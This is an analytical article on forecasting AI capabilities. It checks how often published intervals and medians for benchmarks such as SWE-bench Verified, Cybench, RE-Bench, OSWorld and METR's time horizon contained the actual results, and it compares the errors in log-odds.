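There was also a dispute about which systems were eligible. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% in November. On 16 December the company Simular (2025) announced 72.6% with a method that runs several agents and picks the most promising attempt. The survey's rules forbid using the benchmark's own grader to choose the best of several attempts, because the students had no such help. One trader argued that Simular's method was allowed because it chooses without using the grader's results. AI Digest accepted the score, which raised the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

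The decision came after Epoch AI had written its analysis. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result in the main table, but the appendix with the coverage figures still refers to 66.3%, so the 85.8% coverage for OSWorld was probably calculated with the lower score. Using 72.6%, which is further above the median, would probably reduce that coverage. If it fell to 70%, the same as Cybench's, coverage for the five benchmarks together would be 78.5% instead of 81.4%, still very close to the nominal level.

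## Have the intervals of statistical trend models held up?

The intervals have held up only in part. In the main test, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated trends in February 2025, a few weeks after the AI Digest survey closed, to forecast three of the same benchmarks. They gave 95% intervals for when AI would reach a strong score on each one. AI has now reached all three scores, two of them within the forecast intervals, though one of those intervals was nearly eight years wide. It reached the third about two months before the interval began.

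### From a release date to a benchmark score

The method has two steps. The first is a straight line that relates a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The ratings work like those in chess, so a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of comparisons. The second step is an S-shaped curve that relates the rating to the benchmark score. It is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in between. In symbols:

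rating = a + b × release date

score = S(c + d × rating), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to models that set a new high when they came out, because they wanted to predict the best model available at each date. They fitted the curve to all their models, assuming the best ones follow the same relation as the rest.

Together, the two steps imply that the odds of solving a task (the share solved divided by the share not solved) grow by the same factor every year. If AI's score rises from 50% to 80% in one year, the odds rise from 1 to 4. A year later they should be 16, a score of 94%.

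Forecasting from Chatbot Arena ratings is less simple than fitting a curve directly to benchmark scores over time, but nearly all the leading public models have a rating, while few models have scores on any given new benchmark. Ratings also have no ceiling. However, they only have meaning relative to the other models on the site, and that group keeps changing.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best out of a model. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set-up with a command line, Python and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a low-effort one from their own tests of 17 models and a high-effort one that added results from public leaderboards. Record scores should be compared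 with the high-effort forecast. For RE-Bench they made only a low-effort forecast, because their only data were METR's scores for eight models, obtained without much elicitation.

### What resampling can and cannot capture

The intervals come from the bootstrap. In its usual form, an analyst draws models at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst refits the line and the curve to this sample and notes the date when the curve reaches the target. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 such samples and took their intervals from the percentiles of the resulting dates.

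The width of the interval reflects how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data. When there are only a few models, leaving out one or two can change the slope of the fitted trend a lot, so the interval is wide. RE-Bench had the fewest models and by far the widest interval.

Like METR's date interval, the interval from Pimpale and colleagues does not account for changes in the trend. Every resample contains only models that existed by early 2025, most of which had improved on earlier models mainly through larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might invalidate their predictions and gave this as a reason to expect faster progress than they had forecast.

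A second omission, which they did not discuss, is that their ranges are for the date when the fitted curve reaches the target, not the date when a real model does. This makes the ranges closer to confidence intervals than to prediction intervals.

The date distributions all had a longer tail on the late side, which Pimpale and colleagues took to mean that delays were more uncertain than early arrivals. Much of this asymmetry arises because the waiting time is the distance to the target divided by the speed of progress. If the expected wait is 22 months, halving the speed adds 22 months, but doubling it subtracts only 11. A long late tail would appear even if the true speed was equally likely to be half or double the estimate, so it is weak evidence about whether to expect a late or an early arrival.

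### A backtest of point forecasts

Before making these forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest, which uses only data from before some past date to predict what came next. They sorted 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth.

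They compared six methods. Each started from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Some predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a Chatbot Arena rating or a general capability measure calculated from a model's scores on several benchmarks, then used that to predict the score. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

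| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| General capability measure | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The method they chose, which forecasts from release date via the rating, had an error of 9.5 percentage points. The general capability measure had a slightly lower error, but it requires benchmark scores that many leading models lack. Training compute could not be used for most of those models because companies had stopped publishing it.

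The backtest is reasonable evidence for the choice of method but very little evidence about the intervals, because it measured how far the point forecasts were from the results, not how often a range contained them. Some of its test periods were only two months long, while the median dates in the real forecasts were 13 to 22 months away. It also scored only the few record-setting models, and none of its six benchmarks tested agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools).

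### When AI reached the targets

| Target | Median forecast | 95% interval | First reached | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 | No |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Late 2025 | Yes |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was the best of the three. In February 2026 the record was still about 81%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety testing, reports a score of 80.84%, or 81.4% with a modified prompt. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%.

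Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking abilities, so some lists of records leave it out. gentic.news must have done so when it gave 88.6% as the record in June. Publicly available models seem to have first scored above 90% in July. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists an independent result of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, released on 1 July. The dates with and without Mythos Preview are both well inside the interval, one month and four months after the median.

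AI reached the target close to the median forecast date partly because a sudden jump followed a slow year. To get from 62.2% at the end of 2024 to the 87% forecast for January 2026, the odds of solving a problem had to grow about fourfold. They grew only 2.6-fold, to 80.9%. Mythos Preview then raised them another 3.6-fold in under five months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that its gains were above the company's previous trend and attributes them to specific advances by human researchers. Resampling cannot represent this kind of break in the trend.

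AI reaching 90% at all is also a little odd, because OpenAI's reviewers had found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 problems. A system that scores 93.9% must solve at least 51 of the flawed problems, even if it solves every sound one. The forecast was about the measured score, so it still counts as a hit, but some of the later gains may come from memorized solutions rather than better programming.

### Does the Cybench miss depend on the missing tasks?

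Anthropic ran only 37 of Cybench's 40 tasks on Claude Opus 4.6, citing infrastructure and time constraints. The model solved 93% of them on average, or about 34.4 tasks. If it had failed the other three, it would have scored 86% on the full benchmark, which is below the target.

Opus 4.6 would probably still have reached 90% if the three missing tasks had been included. It needed to solve an average of 1.6 of them, and at its usual success rate it would have solved 2.8. The missing tasks could be unusually hard, but Anthropic gave practical reasons for leaving them out. Anthropic also later found that its grading had marked some correct solutions as wrong, so the original 93% may be too low.

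If Opus 4.6 doesn't count, the next candidate is Mythos Preview in April, the month the interval begins. Anthropic tested it on 35 of the 40 tasks, and it solved each one in all ten attempts. That is 87.5% of the full benchmark, so solving one of the other five would bring it to 90%. On this strictest reading, the forecast could count as a hit, with the crossing at the very start of the interval. The crossing would still be at least seven months before the median.

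The scoring rule matters less, because a looser rule could only have moved the first crossing earlier and made the miss larger. Anthropic's 93% is the average success rate of single attempts. Opus 4.6 scores 100% when a task counts as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds.

### What is a hit worth when the interval spans eight years?

For RE-Bench, the result used here is Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports for five of the seven tasks. The model needed to average about 0.68 on the other two to reach 1.0 overall. If it would have fallen short, the true crossing of 1.0 came later, but it would almost certainly still be within the interval, which runs to May 2033.

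This forecast was at real risk of missing only if the score reached 1.0 before August 2025. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the median human expert on five tasks when given a total of 32 hours. Rising from around the median expert's score of 0.66 to 1.0 by August would have required very fast progress, so the forecast probably held.

The interval was not very informative because it began six months after the paper came out and spanned seven years and nine months. AI matching the expert solutions in either 2026 or 2032 would have been consistent with it. The width was reasonable, since it is hard to estimate a trend from eight models, and Pimpale and colleagues said they were much less certain about this benchmark.

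The interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, makes the comparison concrete. For a 95% interval, each month outside the range costs 40 points. Measuring the dates in months gives:

| Benchmark | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| RE-Bench | 93 | 0 | 93 |
| Cybench | 36 | about 80 | about 116 |

Lower scores are better, so the RE-Bench forecast, whose interval contained the outcome, did only slightly better than the Cybench forecast, whose interval did not. The RE-Bench score was also four times as high as the score for SWE-bench, where the outcome also fell inside the interval. If AI had reached the Cybench target a month later, the outcome would still have fallen outside the interval, but the forecast would have scored about 76, better than the RE-Bench forecast.

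The RE-Bench result also fell early in its interval. A bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time from February 2025 fits the three published dates fairly well, and it puts late 2025 at about the 10th percentile, so an 80% interval might not have contained the result.

Coverage was therefore two out of three, or 67%, against a nominal level of 95%. Three calibrated and independent intervals would produce at least one miss about 14% of the time. The direction of the errors is more suggestive. AI reached the Cybench and RE-Bench targets ten months to a year before the median forecasts, and the SWE-bench target one month after, or four months after if only public models count. The intervals' long tails on the late side did not help cover the largest errors, which were early.

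### The point forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted scores for January 2026, which we can compare with the AI Digest survey's medians for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Trend model | Survey median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the trend model and the survey produced almost the same forecasts, with almost the same errors. The trend model was slightly closer on both, but two benchmarks are too few to justify preferring it. The forecasts may be similar because many survey respondents were extrapolating the same trends by eye.

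Pimpale and colleagues warned that their approach might be "too conservative" because it did not account for models that spend more computing power on each answer. They were right about Cybench and RE-Bench, where results were well above the forecasts, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high. The warning was useful, but readers could not have used it to work out which of the three forecasts to raise.

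The RE-Bench forecast missed by the widest margin. The fitted curve, which had a ceiling of 1.67, would not have reached 1.13 until around the middle of 2027. Some of this gap arises because the forecast assumed that people would continue to put little effort into eliciting the models' best performance, whereas the survey respondents were forecasting the best score anyone would achieve.

The backtest's typical error was 9.5 points, which gives a rough 95% range of about 19 points either side of a forecast. The Cybench error of 16 points falls within that range, but the RE-Bench error of 0.40, which is 24% of the curve's full height, falls outside it.

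### Earlier models gave fewer ranges to check

Many earlier statistical forecasts of benchmark scores have no intervals to check. In 2020 Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's results to extrapolate how later models would do on several language tests. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computing power used in training. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen found that the average over many tasks was predictable but the scores on individual tasks were not.

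That finding may help explain the uneven results above, because Cybench and RE-Bench are both small and specialised, so each is closer to one of Owen's individual tasks than to his average. But *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* notes that Owen's paper and two others gave only point predictions, so his results cannot be added to the count of hits and misses.

### Filling in missing scores is easier

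Newer statistical work does report intervals, but mostly for a different problem, estimating how an existing model would score on a test it hasn't been given. The *Latent Variable Framework* paper gives the example of using the smaller Qwen 2 models to construct an interval for the MMLU score of an untested model in the same family.

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, which uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the scores filled in. Its method describes each model largely by two numbers, which it estimates from the model's known scores and uses to predict the missing ones. In one test, the researchers hid ten scores on each of 23 benchmarks that had at least 30 known scores. They then revealed between five and 20 of each benchmark's other scores and constructed 80% intervals for the hidden ones.

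| Scores revealed | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

This is almost exactly the intended 80% coverage, and the method makes that likely. The researchers set the width of the intervals for each benchmark so that it would have covered 80% of the errors on all the other benchmarks. As long as errors on the new benchmark resemble those, about 80% of its intervals will contain the result. A forecaster can set intervals from past forecasting errors in the same way, but has to assume that next year's errors will resemble them, and a new training method can make that assumption false.

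The same paper includes a test that is closer to forecasting. For each of 27 models released from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, the researchers predicted the model's scores using only data from older models and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores in the table. With ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the other 11. Its reported error of 0.5 points is the error on the best prediction, not a typical one. Having one known score hardly affects the median, so 9.2 points is a fairer guide to how well the method does on a model with few known scores.

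The method also works less well across a gap in time. The researchers predicted scores for the newest third of the models less accurately with data from the oldest third than with data from the middle third. Forecasting a future record involves such a gap, and there are no scores yet from the model that will set it. An 80% interval of 23 points was wide enough for missing scores on well-covered benchmarks. Centred on the January 2026 forecast for Cybench, it would have run from about 54% to 78% and missed the result of 82%.

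## How are forecasts for 2026 doing so far?

AI has progressed faster than most of the 2026 forecasts that can be checked in early December, but most of these questions settle on 31 December. A record score can only rise, so a forecast has missed for good once the record passes the top of its range. If the record is inside or below the range, the result is still undecided, because the record could still rise out of the range or into it.

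An early tally can therefore contain misses in only one direction, so even a forecaster whose errors were evenly balanced would seem to have underestimated progress. The share of the forecast gain that has already happened, considered alongside the time left, is more informative.

Two of the measures used for 2026 can also fall, because the organisations behind them re-estimate old values. One is METR's time horizon. METR revised its test tasks in January, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, which can slightly change the values of existing models.

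### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

After overestimating progress on most benchmarks in 2025, Cotra (2026) published new forecasts on 14 January. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her central 60% interval ran from 15 to around 40 hours.

The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster.

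In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The record had to grow fivefold over the year to reach Cotra's median, and Opus 4.6 alone raised it by a factor of 2.5. METR's estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes Cotra's whole range.

Cotra wrote on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She did not take the 12-hour figure literally and gave more weight to the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. She no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed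 that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

A result of 100 hours would be a very large miss. A bell curve for the logarithm of the horizon fits her three January figures fairly well and puts 100 hours at about the 99th percentile. A result of 45 hours would also be above her range but would be only mildly surprising.

The size of the miss depends mostly on which past trend continues. METR's January revision gives three doubling times, each fitted to a different period. The table's third column extends each trend from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5.3 hours. The last column starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and shows when AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, taken here as 160 hours.

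| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours | January 2027 |

Cotra's median is close to the slowest trend, and even the middle trend ends slightly above her 80th percentile. She made her forecast two weeks before the revision, but the older data already showed the fast trend. On METR's previous tasks, horizons had been doubling every 109 days since 2024. At that rate, they would have grown from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to about 62 hours by the end of 2026. Her range therefore implied less than a 20% chance that this pace would continue.

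In 2025, METR gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when AI would reach a one-month horizon. Nobody has shown that AI has reached it yet, but all three trends in the last column reach it before the interval starts. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the slowest trend would reach it in autumn 2028, inside METR's interval, and the other two would still reach it before the interval starts.

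### What if the horizon is too long to measure?

METR may be unable to tell whether the result is above Cotra's range. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the top of her range was already longer than any task in it. In January, Cotra had already described her 80th percentile as too long for METR to bound accurately in practice. METR was working on longer tasks, but by March she thought her colleagues might struggle to make enough of them to keep up with AI through the end of the year.

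Measuring people on such tasks is slow too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), described the abilities that matter for AI research as also getting harder to measure.

So the time-horizon forecast could be badly wrong without ever officially missing. The record was still below her range based on the estimate for Opus 4.6 alone, but that estimate dates from February, and stronger models have come out since. Her revised forecast is still a guess, but it is better evidence of where the record will be at the end of the year, because she works at METR and knows its tasks well.

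### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Cotra's other benchmark forecast was a median of 169 for the top ECI score. She gave no other percentiles, so it cannot count towards coverage. The record in January was 154, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median is about what another year of that trend would produce.

The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a rise from 154 to 169 is three doublings, which would take the horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours. That is almost exactly Cotra's 80th percentile for the horizon, so her median for the index implied somewhat more progress than her median for the horizon.

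Even that forecast may be too low. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index by November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Twice the old rate would take the index from 154 to 185 in a year, and 1.3 times would take it to 174, which is still above Cotra's median. This is an indirect estimate, because METR was studying progress at Anthropic and any company can set the record.

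### A panel that was nearly overtaken while it was answering

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Its round of 20 April to 11 May included the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. This is the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

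| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Record when the round opened | Record on 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Public | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours |

The new record, from METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview, passed the public's median three days before the round closed. It was only 18 minutes below the experts' median, with more than seven months to go. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, the record would rise by those 18 minutes in less than a month. The result will therefore very likely be above all three medians.

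Like several earlier crowds, the panel worked from an outdated starting point. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about two weeks before the round opened, but METR had not yet published the model's time horizon. The panel's forecast implied a bit more than a doubling in eight months if 1.5 hours was the best AI could do, but almost no further progress given what the new model could do.

The result is good evidence that the central forecasts were too low, but the published medians do not show how uncertain individual panelists were. An expert with a median of 3.4 hours and a 90th percentile of 15 hours, for example, could still have a range that contains the result. The share of panelists whose ranges contained the result therefore cannot be calculated from the medians.

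The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Even at the slow trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, the 80% horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours to eight hours around the end of 2026. The experts' median therefore implies a marked slowdown from that trend.

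### The AI Digest survey and the speed of doubling

The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, shortly before Opus 4.6 came out. AI Futures Project, which helped organise it, invited people to forecast benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Respondents' ranges can't be properly tested until after 31 December.

One of the survey's questions, how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, is also the subject of a Manifold prediction market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March, its traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time of less than three months and a 5% chance to one of more than seven months. Their median was about 3.9 months, and their central 80% interval ran from somewhere below three months to about 6.2 months. The traders made these forecasts after Opus 4.6, and the forecasts do not show how wide the survey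 respondents' ranges were.

The position of METR's January figures in that distribution depends on the period measured. The doubling time is 4.3 months for the trend since 2023, close to the market's median, and 2.9 months for the trend since 2024, in the market's fastest band. That band has no lower limit and held more than a tenth of the probability, so a result could fall outside the 80% interval only by being too slow.

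Doubling time is still better to forecast than the horizon itself, because it depends less on the details of measurement. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An adjustment of that size would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 15 and 18, moving it from below Cotra's range to inside it.

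Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised their views in the same direction as Cotra. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5. They wrote that over the previous three to five months, AI had improved at programming tasks faster than they had expected.

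### Cotra's ten milestones

Cotra's January forecasts also covered ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave each of five easier tasks about an 80% chance and each of five harder ones about 20%, so she expected AI to be able to do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. In August, Cotra (2026) reviewed all ten with the help of two AI models.

AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. Models had finished Pokémon games, and several systems had earned a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. AI could probably also make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and she thought it was on track to make a coherent four-minute video by the end of the year.

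AI had clearly not managed four of the five harder tasks, including organising a wedding for 100 guests. The fifth was to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By then AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but some people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write such a paper unaided. Cotra thought AI had beaten the forecast in spirit.

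Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But by August, AI systems had completed about three of the easier tasks and at most one of the harder ones, which is close to her forecast for December. Her probabilities for these tasks may turn out to be well calibrated, even though her time-horizon forecast was much too low. Each group has only five tasks, so the test is weak, and several of the judgments are debatable.

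Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

### Is the good coverage of 2025 holding?

There is no sign yet that the 2026 forecast intervals are holding up, but too few can be scored to say that they have failed. The 2025 survey's 80% intervals contained the result about 81% of the time. The clearest evidence for 2026 comes from median forecasts that were too low, but medians alone cannot show whether the ranges around them were wide enough. The dates that trend models forecast in early 2025 were a miss for Cybench and a hit for SWE-bench Verified.

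Extrapolating the recent trend in AI hacking ability would also have given too low a forecast for this spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Nobody registered that trend line as a forecast in advance, so this is evidence about the direction of the errors but not about how often results fall inside forecast intervals.

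The jump hardly showed on Cybench because Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score. Ceilings like this could make the final coverage for 2026 overstate how accurate the forecasts were. A forecast of 90% on an old benchmark can be at most ten points too low, however much AI improves, whereas a forecast of the time horizon can be too low by a factor of four.

The underestimates may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these areas, and computers can check the answers automatically. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. That matches Cotra's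 experience with logistics and video, so a forecast range for one of those areas could still hold in a year when ranges for software do not.

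## Were the intervals too narrow, or centred too low?

The 2021 intervals for the two language benchmarks were both too narrow and too low, and the worst of them mainly needed a much higher upper end. The 2025 forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. Comparing the two sets requires a scale other than percentage points, because an error of the same number of points does not mean the same thing at 10% as at 90%.

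### Errors in log-odds

The log-odds of a score is ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of tasks the system solves. It is −2.2 for a score of 10%, 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 3.9 for 98%.

Near 0% or 100%, a few points can represent a lot of progress. A rise from 45% to 55% multiplies the odds of solving a task by 1.5. A rise from 88% to 98% multiplies them by almost seven, because the system now fails on 2% of tasks instead of 12%. The second rise is 1.9 in log-odds, about as large as the 37.6-point error on MATH in June 2022.

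| Forecast | Median | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.4 |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.0 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.6 |
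| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.5 |

RE-Bench is left out because its score is not a share of tasks solved and so cannot be converted to log-odds. The median forecast for it was close to the result.

Converting scores to log-odds makes some errors look larger. In July 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for the top MATH score in June 2025 was 88%, and the record reached at least 94.8%. That error is only 6.8 points, but it is +0.9 in log-odds, nearly as large as the error on Cybench, because the forecast implied more than twice as many failed problems as there were.

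Log-odds can also mislead, because they treat 0% and 100% as the limits of every test. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and starting the scale there instead of at 0% raises the error from +0.4 to +0.6. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems probably keep the highest achievable score well below 100%, so the −0.5 error may partly reflect the test rather than the pace of progress.

If the intervals were only centred too low, the errors would cluster around some value above zero, and moving every forecast up by that amount would fix them. The eight errors average +0.4, but their standard deviation is 0.8. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from −0.2 to +1.1. Six of the eight are positive, which would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Moving all eight medians up by 0.4 would remove only a quarter of the total squared error, and MATH alone accounts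 for two-thirds of that total.

### Widening the MATH interval, or moving it

The 2021 crowd thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. If its 90% interval for June 2022 ended at 20%, the useful range was at most 6.9% to 20%, because 6.9% was already the record.

In log-odds, the interval's upper end of 20% is 0.54 above the crowd's median, and the result is 1.94 above it. To reach the result, the upper half of the interval would have had to be 3.6 times as wide, or the whole interval would have had to move up by 1.4 at the same width. That move gives a range of 23.1% to 50.3% around a median of 37%.

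Minerva's score was published on the last day that counted, so it is easy to see how each correction would have done without it. The table gives interval scores in percentage points, where lower is better and each point by which a result misses a 90% interval adds 20 to the score.

| 90% interval | Score with Minerva (50.3%) | Score without it (6.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 6.9% to 20% | 619 | 13 |
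| Widened, 6.9% to 50.3% | 43 | 43 |
| Moved, 23.1% to 50.3% | 27 | 351 |

If these were the only two possible outcomes, anyone who gave Minerva's result more than a 5% chance would have expected a better score from the widened interval than from the original. They would have needed to be at least 95% sure of such a jump to expect a better score from moving the interval than from widening it. Nobody in 2021 had grounds for that much confidence, but there were good grounds for putting the chance above 5%, because so few systems had attempted the benchmark. A forecaster at the time therefore had reason to raise the interval's upper end, but not to move the whole interval.

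The same crowd's forecast for June 2025 had a median of 52% and a range of about 40% to 60%, but the record was at least 94.8%. Neither widening the range nor moving it up is enough to include that result. Making the range 3.6 times as wide in log-odds gives 16% to 78%, and moving it up by 1.4 in log-odds gives 73% to 86%. Doing both gives 44% to 93%, which is still too low. The median was 2.8 too low in log-odds, and no reasonable widening would have made up for that.

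A reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) asked whether it would be reasonable to bet against the market even more aggressively. The AI Digest survey shows how that might have turned out. If its respondents had raised their medians by 1.4 to correct for the error on MATH, they would have forecast 87% on Cybench, 86% on OSWorld, 73% on FrontierMath and 97% on SWE-bench Verified. Only the Cybench forecast would have improved, and the average size of the four errors would have risen from 0.5 to 1.1.

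The small Metaculus group's forecasts were higher on all four benchmarks, which makes them close to a version of this test. The group's error was only +0.1 on OSWorld and fell to +0.7 on Cybench. But its forecasts were 0.7 too high on SWE-bench Verified and 1.0 too high on FrontierMath, so its average error was slightly larger than the survey's.

About 81% of the survey respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, so the intervals needed little correction. Widening them would have done less damage but made them nearly useless. Someone who gave 45% to 75% on OSWorld would have had to give 15% to 95%.

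The direction of the errors can also change from one year to the next. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high, but her time-horizon forecast for 2026 already looked too low by March, as she recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Lowering it to make up for the 2025 errors would have made it worse.

### How much can a few results prove?

For June 2022, the chance of no misses is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and the chance of exactly one is 29.2%, which leaves about a 5% chance of two or more. For the trend model, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

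The counts are even less informative than these figures suggest. If two of four forecast intervals contain the result, the 95% confidence interval for the forecasters' true coverage runs from 7% to 93%; if two of three do, it runs from 9% to 99%. A good chance of telling 80% coverage from 65% would require about 50 or 60 independent results.

Both calculations assume that benchmark results are independent, but one advance can raise many benchmark scores together, as GPT-4 did in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in 2025. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability.

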